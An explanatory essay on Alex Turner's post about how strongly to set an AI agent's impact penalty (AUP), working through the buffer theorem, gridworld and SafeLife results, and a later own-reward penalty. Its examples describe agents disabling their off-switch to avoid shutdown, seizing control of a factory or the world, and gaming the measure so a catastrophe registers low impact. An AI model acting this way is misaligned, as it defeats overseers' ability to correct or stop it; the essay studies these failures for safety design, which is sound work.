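# "How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?": How Strongly to Penalize an AI Agent's Impact

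## What an impact penalty is and why its strength matters

An impact measure is a rule that grades how much an AI agent's plan changes things. Designers can subtract a multiple of that grade from the agent's score, and this subtraction is called an impact penalty. They hope it will lead an agent with a flawed objective to do small wrong things instead of large ones. In February 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner published a post, *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, about how large the multiple should be. If it is too large, the agent does nothing, and if it is too small, the penalty never outweighs what a destructive plan gains. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), had already used eleven posts of the fifteen-post sequence *Reframing Impact* to explain what impact is and why capable agents tend to have so much of it.

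### Frank and the pinkest object

Most objectives leave things out. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to filter spam from an email account. A weak system will do this roughly as its makers intended, by sorting incoming messages. A very powerful one could also shut down the internet, and the goal as written doesn't penalize that.

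Designers can often correct a bad objective after seeing what it leads to, but *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that the correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place is a nuisance, but if it breaks expensive equipment, giving it a better objective won't undo the damage.

Turner's post uses the example of a cartoon robot called Frank, who is programmed to fetch the pinkest object he can find. Each object stands for a plan. Its pinkness is the plan's utility, meaning the score the programmed objective gives it, and its distance from Frank is the plan's impact. One of the objects is very pink but also very dangerous. Frank isn't malicious, but pinkness doesn't take danger into account, so he will bring that object back if it is the pinkest within reach.

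Turner wants an impact measure to be easy to specify, put catastrophes far away, and put reasonable plans nearby. (In the opening post of *Reframing Impact*, Turner credits Rohin Shah with suggesting these requirements.) A reasonable plan is one that does the job well enough for its designers and isn't catastrophic. The requirements are in tension. A measure that assigns every plan an enormous impact puts catastrophes far away, but it is useless because it puts reasonable plans far away too. A complete account of everything people care about would presumably separate the two kinds of plan very well, but nobody knows how to write one, and a designer who did could give it to Frank as his objective. Turner argues for a safeguard because it should still work when designers have tried and failed to specify the right goal.

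### Attainable utility and the AUP penalty

Physical change is a poor measure of impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed picking out details of the world that a low-impact agent should leave roughly unchanged, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought it would take millions of these details, if not billions, to constrain a superintelligent system.

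Turner instead measures attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation, not what it has achieved so far. If the goal is making money, for example, attainable utility reflects the most someone could earn over the next year rather than the money they have now. Going on a hike lowers a person's attainable utility for getting to the airport quickly. Breaking a vase lowers it for every goal that involves vases. Making one paperclip hardly changes it for any goal, while turning the planet into paperclips drastically lowers it for nearly every goal except having paperclips.

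Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is Turner's method of penalizing actions that change these quantities. The designers give the agent its task and also a set of auxiliary rewards, which are other goals that serve only to measure impact. In the version that Turner and colleagues published in 2019, an agent in situation *s* that considers an action *a* gets this reward:

AUP reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

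Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

The task reward is whatever the flawed objective gives for the action. Each Q is an attainable utility. For example, Q₁(s, a) is how much of the first auxiliary reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as it could, with later reward counting for less than earlier reward. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. So the penalty adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, how much the action changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing at this step. Dividing by the scale, which is the total of those abilities under inaction, keeps the result from depending on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty strength is λ.

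Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 7 and 8 if it acts. The changes are 3 and 2, so the penalty is 5. Dividing it by the scale of 16 gives about 0.31. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, an action worth 1 on the task scores about 0.79 after the penalty.

The penalty also rose because the second goal became easier. Turner and colleagues deliberately use absolute changes. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off can keep all its abilities by avoiding shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for this, because the agent would have more abilities than if it were off.

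The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and still got cautious behavior in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves from square to square. Turner's wider argument for watching an agent's abilities rests on his catastrophic convergence conjecture. He proposes that goals out of line with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because the best way to pursue them is to gain power at other people's expense. If so, an agent that gains little power is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

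The gridworlds also show how λ affects the agent's behavior. In one of them, the agent has to reach a goal square without pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. When λ was small, the side effects began to come back. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task, because the reward for success was negative. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward and every Q drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so their ratio is exactly 1 and the reward for success is 1 − λ.

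Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might misrepresent what people want. But λ is only meaningful relative to the units of that reward. If designers double every task reward, they must also double λ to get the same behavior, so they can't assume that a value that worked on one problem will work on another.

### A hard limit and a penalty

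The fruit post leaves AUP's details aside and works with any finite set of plans, each with a utility and an impact. It has one dial, R, the impact allowance, and two ways of using it:

- Hard limit: choose the plan with the highest utility among those whose impact is at most R.
- Penalty: choose the plan with the highest value of utility − impact/R.

R is a search radius around Frank under the hard limit, but under the penalty it is the amount of impact the agent will accept for one more unit of utility. Turner divides impact by R so that a higher R makes the agent less cautious under both rules. AUP instead multiplies impact by λ, so R = 1/λ, and a cautious designer wants a high λ or a low R. To apply the results to a learning agent, Turner defines utility as the total discounted task reward that a policy earns from the start, and impact as the total discounted penalty it incurs, before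 multiplying by λ.

R can be too small or too large. When R is close enough to zero, dividing by it magnifies tiny differences in impact until utility stops mattering. A plan with a utility of 0 and an impact of 0.99 then beats one with a utility of a billion and an impact of 1, and if doing nothing has no impact, the agent does nothing. When R is very large, impact/R is close to zero, so the agent picks the plan with the highest utility, as it would without an impact measure. Frank then gets the dangerous object, however good the measure is. Six years after the fruit post, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still listed the lack of a principled way to choose λ among AUP's main limitations.

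The two rules differ in between. Under a penalty, an agent will accept any amount of impact if the plan scores high enough, whereas a hard limit excludes plans that exceed it, whatever their score. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose formula also subtracts a scaled penalty from a task score, dealt with this by capping the score. Turner does the same in his main safety condition, where utility runs from 0 to 1. He mostly works with the penalty because it tends to keep catastrophes from winning until higher values of R than the hard limit does. A plan that improves slightly on its predecessor but has much more impact will win at some setting of the hard limit, but may never win under the penalty.

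### Mowing lawns and delivering newspapers

Turner explains the penalty rule with a choice of odd jobs. Mowing a lawn takes 1 hour and pays $20, a newspaper route takes 4 hours and pays $45, and tending a garden takes 1 hour and pays $15. Dollars stand for utility and hours for impact, so R is measured in hours per dollar, and 1/R is the dollar value of an hour of free time to the person choosing.

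The route pays $45 for four hours, and the lawn pays $20 for one. Someone who chooses the route over the lawn works three more hours for $25 more, so the route is better only when an hour is worth less than 25/3 dollars, about $8.33. The route's hourly rate of 45/4, or $11.25, is the wrong threshold because it compares the route with staying at home instead of with the lawn. If an hour is worth $11.25, the route is worth 45 − 45 = 0 after subtracting the value of the time, while the lawn is worth 20 − 11.25 = $8.75.

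| Worth of an hour | R (hours per dollar) | Lawn, net | Newspapers, net | Garden, net | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | 0.04 | −$5.00 | −$55.00 | −$10.00 | Stay at home |
| $11.25 | 0.089 | $8.75 | $0.00 | $3.75 | Lawn |
| $8.33 | 0.12 | $11.67 | $11.67 | $6.67 | Lawn and newspapers tie |
| $5.00 | 0.20 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $10.00 | Newspapers |

The agent never chooses the garden, because the lawn pays more for the same hour. The lawn is the low-hanging fruit of the title, and R determines how much impact the agent will accept. Compared with doing nothing, the newspaper deal pays $11.25 an hour, but once the agent has chosen the lawn, switching to the deal adds only $8.33 for each extra hour. Turner proves that the same thing happens whenever one plan overtakes the current favorite before a second, higher-scoring plan does. The second plan is always a worse trade-off when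 measured from the first than from the old favorite.

The general rule takes two lines. Let plan B have more utility than plan A and at least as much impact. B beats A when

utility(B) − impact(B)/R > utility(A) − impact(A)/R

and rearranging gives

R > (impact(B) − impact(A)) / (utility(B) − utility(A)).

The higher-impact plan wins once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. For the route and the lawn, that threshold is 3/25, or 0.12 hours per dollar, which is where the table shows a tie.

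Suppose A is a reasonable plan with a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and B is a catastrophe with an impact of 10. If the objective assigns B a utility of 0.7, B overtakes A at R = 9/0.1 = 90. If it assigns B the full 1.0, B overtakes A at R = 9/0.4 = 22.5. The more a flawed objective overrates a terrible plan, the sooner that plan wins as the designers raise R, and they may have no idea how much the objective overrates any particular plan.

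A natural approach is to start with R very low and raise it a little at a time until the agent does something useful. Turner had already proposed this, and *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* reported experimental support for it, but only from small gridworlds with one known side effect in each. Armstrong and Levinstein were doubtful about doing this with a powerful AI. They wrote that the designers might take a million small steps through the range where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one on the next step. They also thought there might be no safe range, because people would notice and discuss almost anything the AI did. That attention alone could change economic policy or the course of AI development, so the AI's only options would be to do nothing or to have a large impact.

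The fruit post answers the first worry with a theorem about the gap between the R at which a reasonable plan wins and the R at which a catastrophe could. The second worry is about the measure itself. Turner assumes that the designers already have an impact measure with the three properties and only need to know how strongly to apply it. The theorem doesn't depend on whether AUP is such a measure, either in the form given here or in the later own-reward form, which penalizes an agent for becoming better able to do its own task.

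## When a safe and useful setting exists

An example with three plans shows when raising R slowly works and when it can't. Suppose an agent can do nothing (utility 0, impact 0), carry out a reasonable plan with an impact of 1, or cause a catastrophe with an impact of 3. Its flawed objective gives the catastrophe the top score of 1. The example and the calculations in the table are new, not from Turner's post. The table applies the two rules with the reasonable plan worth either 0.7 or 0.3.

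| Rule | Utility of the reasonable plan | Agent does nothing | Agent picks the reasonable plan | Agent picks the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.7 | R below 1.43 | R from 1.43 to 6.67 | R above 6.67 |
| Penalty | 0.3 | R below 3 | Never | R above 3 |
| Hard limit | 0.7 or 0.3 | R below 1 | R from 1 to just under 3 | R of 3 or more |

Dividing extra impact by extra utility gives the penalty's thresholds. The plan worth 0.7 overtakes doing nothing at R = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the catastrophe overtakes that plan at R = (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.7), or about 6.67. A plan worth 0.3 wouldn't overtake doing nothing until R = 1/0.3, or about 3.33, but the catastrophe overtakes doing nothing earlier, at R = 3. No value of R makes this plan the best choice, so raising R in smaller steps doesn't help.

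The catastrophe yields 1/3 of a point of utility per unit of impact, so a plan with an impact of 1 can score highest under the penalty only if its utility is more than 1/3.

Engineers face the same problem when they train neural networks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty with a fixed weight is often the wrong way to enforce a firm requirement, because there may be no weight that leads to the solution a hard limit would find. Their simplest example is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) under a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the weight on sin(x) is below 1, the penalty method gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, the answer jumps to x = 0, where cos(x) is largest. No weight produces the correct answer, which lies between these two points.

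In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020) proves that any plan that wins at some R under the penalty also wins at some R under the hard limit. Some plans win only under the hard limit, which TurnTrout counts in the penalty's favor. But when the reasonable plan is worth 0.3, the penalty excludes the only useful plan.

The penalty sometimes gives designers more room than the hard limit, though. When the reasonable plan is worth 0.7, the highest safe and useful setting is 4.67 times the lowest under the penalty, but only 3 times the lowest under the hard limit. With these impacts, the penalty gives the wider relative range whenever the reasonable plan is worth more than 0.6. So the penalty suits designers who are confident that their objective scores good plans highly. Designers without that confidence are better off with the hard limit, which works the same way whatever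 the reasonable plan scores, as long as it scores more than doing nothing.

### The buffer theorem

Turner calls this relative room a buffer. Suppose a reasonable plan is optimal by the time R reaches R₁, and no catastrophe can be optimal until R reaches R₂. The buffer is α if R₂ is at least (1 + α) × R₁. With a buffer of 1, designers who have just reached R₁ could double R before a catastrophe became possible.

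Turner's Theorem 11 guarantees a buffer from four numbers:

- C, a floor on catastrophic impact: no catastrophe has less impact than this.
- S, a ceiling on the impact of reasonable plans, leaving out any plan that another one beats outright.
- High, the utility of the best reasonable plan.
- Low, the utility of the worst reasonable plan.

The impact ratio r is C/S. The theorem uses a range of utilities because a guarantee about one particular plan would be nearly useless. Turner points out that if another plan scored 0.0000001 less and had slightly less impact, the bound on when the agent must choose the first plan could be ten million times that plan's impact. Designers don't care which of two nearly identical reasonable plans the agent picks, so they only need to know when it will stop picking inadequate ones.

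Take the best reasonable plan, whose utility is high and whose impact is at most S. An inadequate plan has a utility below low, and its impact can't be less than 0. Moving from the inadequate plan to the best reasonable one therefore adds more than high − low in utility and at most S in impact. The best reasonable plan beats every inadequate plan once

R ≥ S / (high − low).

The agent might still prefer some other harmless plan to this one, but only a plan that scores at least low.

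A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1 and an impact of at least C. Doing nothing has a utility of at least 0 and, by assumption, no impact. So a catastrophe can't beat doing nothing until R reaches C. Dividing C by S/(high − low) gives the simple test:

r × (high − low) ≥ 1 + α.

The refined test compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan. That plan has a utility of at least low and an impact of at most S, so switching to the catastrophe adds at least C − S in impact and at most 1 − low in utility. The catastrophe can't win until R reaches (C − S)/(1 − low), and dividing this by S/(high − low) gives

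(r − 1) × (high − low) / (1 − low) ≥ 1 + α.

The derivation assumes the worst case, in which the objective gives a catastrophe the maximum score, so designers don't need to know every available plan or how much their objective overrates a catastrophe.

Turner's example has r = 10, with reasonable plans worth between 0.4 and 0.7. If S is 1, the agent stops choosing inadequate plans by R = 1/0.3, or 3.33. The simple test rules out catastrophes until R = 10, which is 3 times as high, so α = 2. The refined test rules them out until R = 9/0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times as high, so α = 3.5. The post gives the refined buffer as 4.5, which is 1 + α rather than α. The error matters little in practice, because Turner thinks even a buffer of 2 is probably more than designers need.

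The buffer shrinks as the range of acceptable plans narrows. If the designers in this example reject any plan worth less than 0.5, the refined test gives 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6, and α falls from 3.5 to 2.6. In one of the post's exercises, r is 7 and the utility gap is 0.5, so the simple test gives 3.5 and the largest guaranteed α is 2.5.

The refined test is easier to pass than the simple test only if r × low is greater than 1, although the post describes it as always easier. With r = 3 and reasonable plans worth between 0.2 and 0.7, the simple test gives 1.5 and the refined test only 1.25. Both tests are valid, so designers can use whichever gives the larger buffer.

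The simple test also separates the two cases in the three-plan example. Doing nothing is the only inadequate plan, so low can be almost 0. When the reasonable plan is worth 0.7, the test gives about 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, which guarantees a buffer of about 1.1. When it is worth 0.3, the test gives 0.9 and there is no guarantee.

The true range in the first case is 4.67, more than twice what the test guarantees. The same four numbers would support a stronger guarantee, although Turner doesn't derive one. A catastrophe has to beat the best reasonable plan as well as the worst, so it can't win until R reaches (C − S)/(1 − high). That threshold is exactly 6.67 in the three-plan example and 9/0.3 = 30 in Turner's, for a buffer of 8. Designers whose numbers fail the published tests may therefore still have a safe range.

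### A plan worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰

In the comments, Donald Hobson asked what would happen if the AI found a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hobson thought such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe, and concluded that a constraint is better than a scaling factor. The arithmetic supports this conclusion if utility has no ceiling. At R = 1, subtracting 10⁵⁰ from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ makes almost no difference, and the plan beats doing nothing at any R above 10⁻⁹⁵⁰.

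Turner replied that utility runs from 0 to 1, and that the penalty is fine if the conditions of Theorem 11 hold. This is correct, but rescaling an open-ended objective to that range can leave the useful job with a tiny score, which then requires a very large r. Suppose the designers divide every score by the largest one, so that takeover scores 1. If the useful job was worth a millionth as much as takeover, it now scores 0.000001, and r has to exceed a million to pass the simple test. If the only other options are takeover and doing nothing, and takeover has less than a million times the job's impact, no value of R will get the job done. With Hobson's numbers, a job worth 10 points before rescaling would need an r above 10⁹⁹⁹.

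The objective therefore has to level off once the job is done. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted their cap on the task score to work this way, with a maximum the agent can easily get close to. For example, an objective for making paperclips could give the maximum score of 1 for ten or more. Making a planet's worth would then have more impact than making ten without scoring any higher, so the agent would never choose it.

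Leveling off doesn't remove every incentive to take over if the score is an expected value. Suppose the ordinary plan has a 99% chance of producing the ten paperclips, and the agent could make success certain by seizing control of the factory and everyone who might interfere. If the plans have impacts of 1 and 3 respectively, the ordinary plan scores best when R is between about 1.01 and 2/0.01 = 200. The designers have a wide range to choose from, but above 200 the takeover scores higher.

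Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a similar result for agents that receive a fixed penalty for forbidden actions. If the agent can value its actions at any number, no finite penalty will always keep it to the permitted ones. If its values lie between −M and M, only a penalty greater than 2M, the width of that range, is guaranteed to work. In one of Balogh's examples, an agent gets a reward of 3 for bringing someone water and a penalty of 1,000 for neglecting them to do its own task. The penalty stops working once the reward for the task exceeds 1,003.

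Balogh's alternative is a veto that determines which actions are allowed before the agent's own values are considered. A hard limit on impact puts safety first in the same way. Designers could instead put the task first, by setting a required utility and having the agent choose the least impactful plan that reaches it. In the three-plan example, a required utility of 0.25 selects the reasonable plan whether it is worth 0.7 or 0.3, and the designers don't have to choose R. But if they require 0.8, only the catastrophic plan qualifies, and the agent carries it out. Putting safety first is better for designers who are unsure of their numbers, because too strict a limit leaves the agent idle, whereas too high a required utility causes the catastrophe.

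Turner acknowledges that the buffer is simpler under a hard limit, where it depends only on how much more impact the first catastrophe has than the first reasonable plan.

### Raising R from a tiny value

The theorem guarantees that R has a safe range, but knowing r alone doesn't tell designers where that range is. Turner illustrates this with an exercise in which a team is about to launch a capable AI with a good impact measure and a proven buffer of 1. The team plans to start at R = 1 and raise R modestly until it gets good results. This plan is unsafe because nothing shows that R = 1 is below the catastrophic range.

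The three-plan example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the team measures impact in units ten times as large, so the reasonable plan, worth 0.7, has an impact of 0.1 and the catastrophe has an impact of 0.3. The ratio is still 3, but the safe range for R now runs from 0.143 to 0.667. At R = 1, after the penalty, the catastrophe scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the reasonable plan scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the agent chooses the catastrophe on the team's first trial.

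Turner suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it in steps of that size until the agent does the job well enough.

The steps can grow as R does. Because the buffer is relative, designers can multiply R by any number up to 1 + α without jumping over the safe range. With a buffer of 1, they can keep doubling R, because if R is still below R₁, twice R is below 2 × R₁, where the AI still won't choose a catastrophe. If the safe range begins at a billion times the starting value, doubling reaches it in about 30 steps, while paperclip-sized steps would take about a billion. This also answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry that the designers might go from an idle AI to a dangerous one in a single step, provided the buffer exists.

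Designers who also know S, the impact ceiling itself, can set R just above S/(high − low) without searching. If the test is satisfied, the theorem guarantees a reasonable plan on the first try. Turner's claim that four numbers are enough to set the impact level refers to this case.

Designers have to start with an R that is too low and raise it. In ordinary machine learning, engineers can find the right penalty weight by trying one value that is too low and one that is too high, then narrowing the range. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven training runs this way to get a network that kept about half of its parameters. Overshooting there wastes some computing time, but an R that is too high could cause the catastrophe the designers are trying to avoid. Overman and Bayati's method, which raises λ after observed failures and lowers it after safe actions, is unsuitable for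 a one-time catastrophe for the same reason, though it can control how often an agent makes repeated mistakes.

Testing can also change the situation. The theorem covers a single choice from a fixed set of plans. If an agent carries out a plan at one setting, its options and their impacts may be different at the next, so the designers would need to check that their bounds still hold. They could avoid this by having the agent report its plan before acting, but then they would have to trust the report and be able to recognize a bad plan from its description.

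### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the agent always finds the plan with the best score after the penalty, but real systems search imperfectly. In the three-plan example at R = 5, with the reasonable plan worth 0.7, that plan scores 0.5 after the penalty, the catastrophe scores 0.4, and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent overlooks the reasonable plan, it will choose the catastrophe. Keeping R below 3, the simple test's limit, is safer in this respect because the catastrophe then scores less than doing nothing, an option any agent can easily consider. Designers who rely on the refined test can set R higher, but they depend on the agent finding a good plan.

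The four bounds also have to be true, and some are much harder to establish than others. The derivation needs only one available plan at the top of the reasonable range with an impact of at most S, and the designers may be able to describe one in detail. The floor C has to hold for every catastrophe, including any that a capable agent might find and its designers haven't thought of. The theorem makes the question more precise, though establishing C is still the hardest part. Turner accepts that arguments about the ratio will be informal, but thinks they will at least be "informal reasoning about the right thing", which is better than a feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough.

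For the same reason, the agent must not be able to game the measure. Suppose it can carry out the catastrophe in the three-plan example with a measured impact of 1 instead of 3. The catastrophe then has a higher utility than the reasonable plan and no more measured impact. The agent therefore chooses it at every R above 1 under the penalty and at every R of 1 or more under the hard limit, so no setting makes the agent both safe and useful.

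## Whether AUP leaves room for useful work

Whether the buffer theorem helps with AUP depends on how heavily AUP penalizes useful plans compared with catastrophic ones. Turner and two groups of co-authors ran relevant experiments in 2019 and 2020, applying the original measure, which uses auxiliary rewards, to weak agents in small simulated worlds.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues used five gridworld levels in 2019, including the one with the crate. In the others, the agent should avoid knocking into a person, leave its own off-switch working, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and stay out of the way of a moving pallet. The researchers gave 1 point for finishing the task and deducted 2 for the side effect, though the agent never observed the deduction. Finishing with the side effect therefore scored −1, which was worse than the 0 for doing nothing.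 With λ at 0.67, an AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead got the best possible result on every level. An agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner, knocked into the person and disabled the off-switch.

A simpler version of AUP, which compares acting with waiting for a single step, also disabled the off-switch. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, another post in the *Reframing Impact* sequence, Turner explains that waiting is worth nearly as much as disabling the switch, because the agent can still disable it one step later. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it a step later is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If disabling the switch were compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. Turner solved this by comparing the two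 options after several steps of waiting.

The one-step version left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it never reached the goal, so no single λ made it both safe around the switch and useful elsewhere. Penalizing only losses of ability fails on the same level, for the reason given earlier. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports the same failure in similar tests, but also points out that penalizing gains can get in the way of changes that people want.

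Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live, die and spread across a large grid. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red ones. It was supposed to leave green patterns alone, but its reward didn't depend on them. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They used only one auxiliary reward, the output of a small neural network trained to compress views of the game into a single number.

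During training, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns, easier levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build gray patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build gray patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

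Turner and colleagues also tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on newly generated versions of the easier building levels. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half its side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. These values aren't comparable with those from the gridworlds, because the SafeLife penalty isn't divided by the scale.

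SafeLife is good evidence that a useful value of λ can exist in a fairly complicated world. It is weaker evidence that designers could find one safely, because the researchers started with a low λ and raised it. They did this because an agent penalized heavily too early learns to do nothing. Turner's procedure for a dangerous agent instead starts with a high λ and lowers it. Mistakes during training do no harm in a game, but the paper acknowledges that an AUP agent can still make serious ones.

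The evidence hadn't moved far beyond this by 2026. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, judged that impact measures, including AUP, were applicable only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require observing the state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating a finished system. Developers more often limit the damage from a bad objective by keeping a model close to an earlier version or stopping its training early, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), and both methods also limit how useful the system can become.

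Other proposals use versions of AUP as a component. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes one in a formal design for agents that accept shutdown, and gives the penalty strict priority over the task reward. Overman and Bayati kept the form of the penalty but replaced attainable utilities with scores from overseers, and tested this version on coding tasks and text games. Neither tests whether Turner's own measure leaves a capable agent free to do ambitious work.

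Turner was optimistic in 2020 that AUP would basically solve the side-effect problem for AI below human level. In 2021 he added that it would probably have problems when an agent's effects are far away. Breaking a nearby object changes what the agent can do, but harm on the other side of the world may not.

### A penalty on the agent's own ability

Turner didn't expect auxiliary rewards to restrain a very capable agent. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is a good proxy for power. The agent could build a machine that monitors the agent's behavior and, if the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake, cuts its chances of survival back to their original level. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained for its real task.

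Two days after the fruit post, Turner proposed a different penalty, reached through four changes:

1. Use the agent's own task reward in place of the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power in order to do its task better, and it can't become better at the task without this measure rising.
2. Leave out the reward that the action earns immediately. Otherwise the agent pays a penalty for every bit of useful work, when the aim is only to stop it from gaining power. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.
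3. Divide by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner thought that going from 90% to 99% of the maximum could require far more power than going from 50% to 90%. The old scale would have made the penalty smaller as the agent grew more powerful.
4. Penalize only increases. A cautious plan often leaves the agent less able to maximize its reward, and there is no reason to discourage that.

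The result is what Turner calls equation 5:

Penalty(s, a) = λ × max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V(s) is the most task reward the agent can expect to collect from its present situation. V(after a) is the same quantity one step later if the agent takes action a, and V(after ∅) is that quantity if it does nothing. Q(s, ∅) is the task reward it can expect if it does nothing for one step and then pursues the task as well as it can. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, so the agent does nothing.

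Turner argued that the designers would then only need equation 5 to penalize catastrophic plans perhaps ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan. A tenfold gap is enough only if the objective also scores useful plans well above useless ones, as the buffer tests require. The question is whether equation 5 produces a gap like that.

### What a plan costs under equation 5

The calculations here are new but follow from Turner's formula. Suppose the best step available for the agent's task is preparatory, meaning that it earns nothing immediately. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Then V(s) is γ × V(after a), and Q(s, ∅) is γ × V(after ∅). The denominator is therefore γ times the numerator, and the penalty is λ/γ. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is 1.01λ for any such step, from sweeping a floor to seizing a power station.

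AUP penalizes a preparatory step in proportion to how much better it leaves the agent than waiting would. A step with 1% of the best step's advantage over waiting gets 1% of its penalty.

Penalties add up over a long project and can deter an agent from harmless work. Suppose the best thing an agent can do is a harmless job with 100 preparatory steps and a reward of 1 at the end. After discounting, the penalties add up to about 64λ and the reward is worth 0.37, so the agent will do the job only if λ is below about 0.006. The total penalty also depends on how finely the designers divide time. If they split the same work into 1,000 shorter steps and adjust the discount to match, it becomes about ten times as large.

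AUP leaves more room for a small job when the optimal policy is to take over the world. Suppose takeover is worth 1,000 points at the start and requires 50 preparatory steps. With γ at 0.99, the agent loses 10 points by waiting one step. The takeover's penalties add up to about 40λ, so it beats doing nothing until λ reaches about 25. The small job needs one preparatory step, which raises the agent's attainable utility by 0.1 compared with waiting, and then earns 1 point. Its penalty is λ × 0.1/10, or 0.01λ, so it beats doing nothing until λ reaches about 99. If these are the only options, the agent will do the small job and not take over for any λ between about 25 and 99.

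But if the small job needs five such steps, its total penalty is about 0.049λ, so it is worth doing only when λ is below about 19. Takeover scores higher at all those values, so the agent never does the job. Equation 5 can therefore leave room for useful work, but mainly for short jobs whose preparations do little to help the agent maximize its objective.

Turner ran one check, on the off-switch level, where the agent with equation 5 leaves the switch alone over a wider range of λ values than the original one-step agent. It disables the switch and completes the level only when λ is 0.125 or less, while the original does so when λ is 1 or less.

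When waiting would lead to shutdown, V(after ∅) falls to zero, which makes the numerator large, but the denominator grows with it. The penalty for disabling the switch is then λ/γ, the same as for any other preparatory step on the best route, so the improvement has less to do with the switch than it might seem. Turner likewise attributes the penalty to following the optimal policy before reaching the goal. A threshold of 0.125 is about what the formula gives for a route with eight such steps and a reward of 1, so the agent would presumably disable the switch at a higher λ if the route were shorter. The agent can't reach the goal in this level without disabling the switch, so the best it can do is fail the task. The level therefore can't be used to test whether equation 5 permits useful work.

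### Doing nothing or maximizing

Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, who had developed a related measure called relative reachability, doubted that λ had a useful middle setting. Krakovna thought that basing the penalty on the task reward set the two directly against each other, so the agent would probably do nothing when λ was high and simply maximize its reward when λ was low.

Shah questioned whether the idea behind the equation made sense. To optimize for something over time, an agent has to put itself in a position to get more of it later. If it can't do that, it can only take whatever reward is available immediately, which would make the agent useless. Shah thought the auxiliary rewards had been the valuable part of AUP because they were a good stand-in for power, and preferred simpler ways of making an agent optimize less hard.

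Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also contrasted two agents that each make ten paperclips a day, one of which has far more power because it has taken over the planet and could make millions.

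Shah answered that the instruction works because people already know roughly what counts as upgrading a machine. He added that even then it is unclear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy another factory, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to steel that produces fewer defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. This is the harder case for Turner, because medical research consists largely of becoming more able to cure a disease. If research is the agent's best route to its reward, each experiment that only brings a cure closer is penalized by about λ under equation 5. Turner called these good questions and put off a fuller answer.

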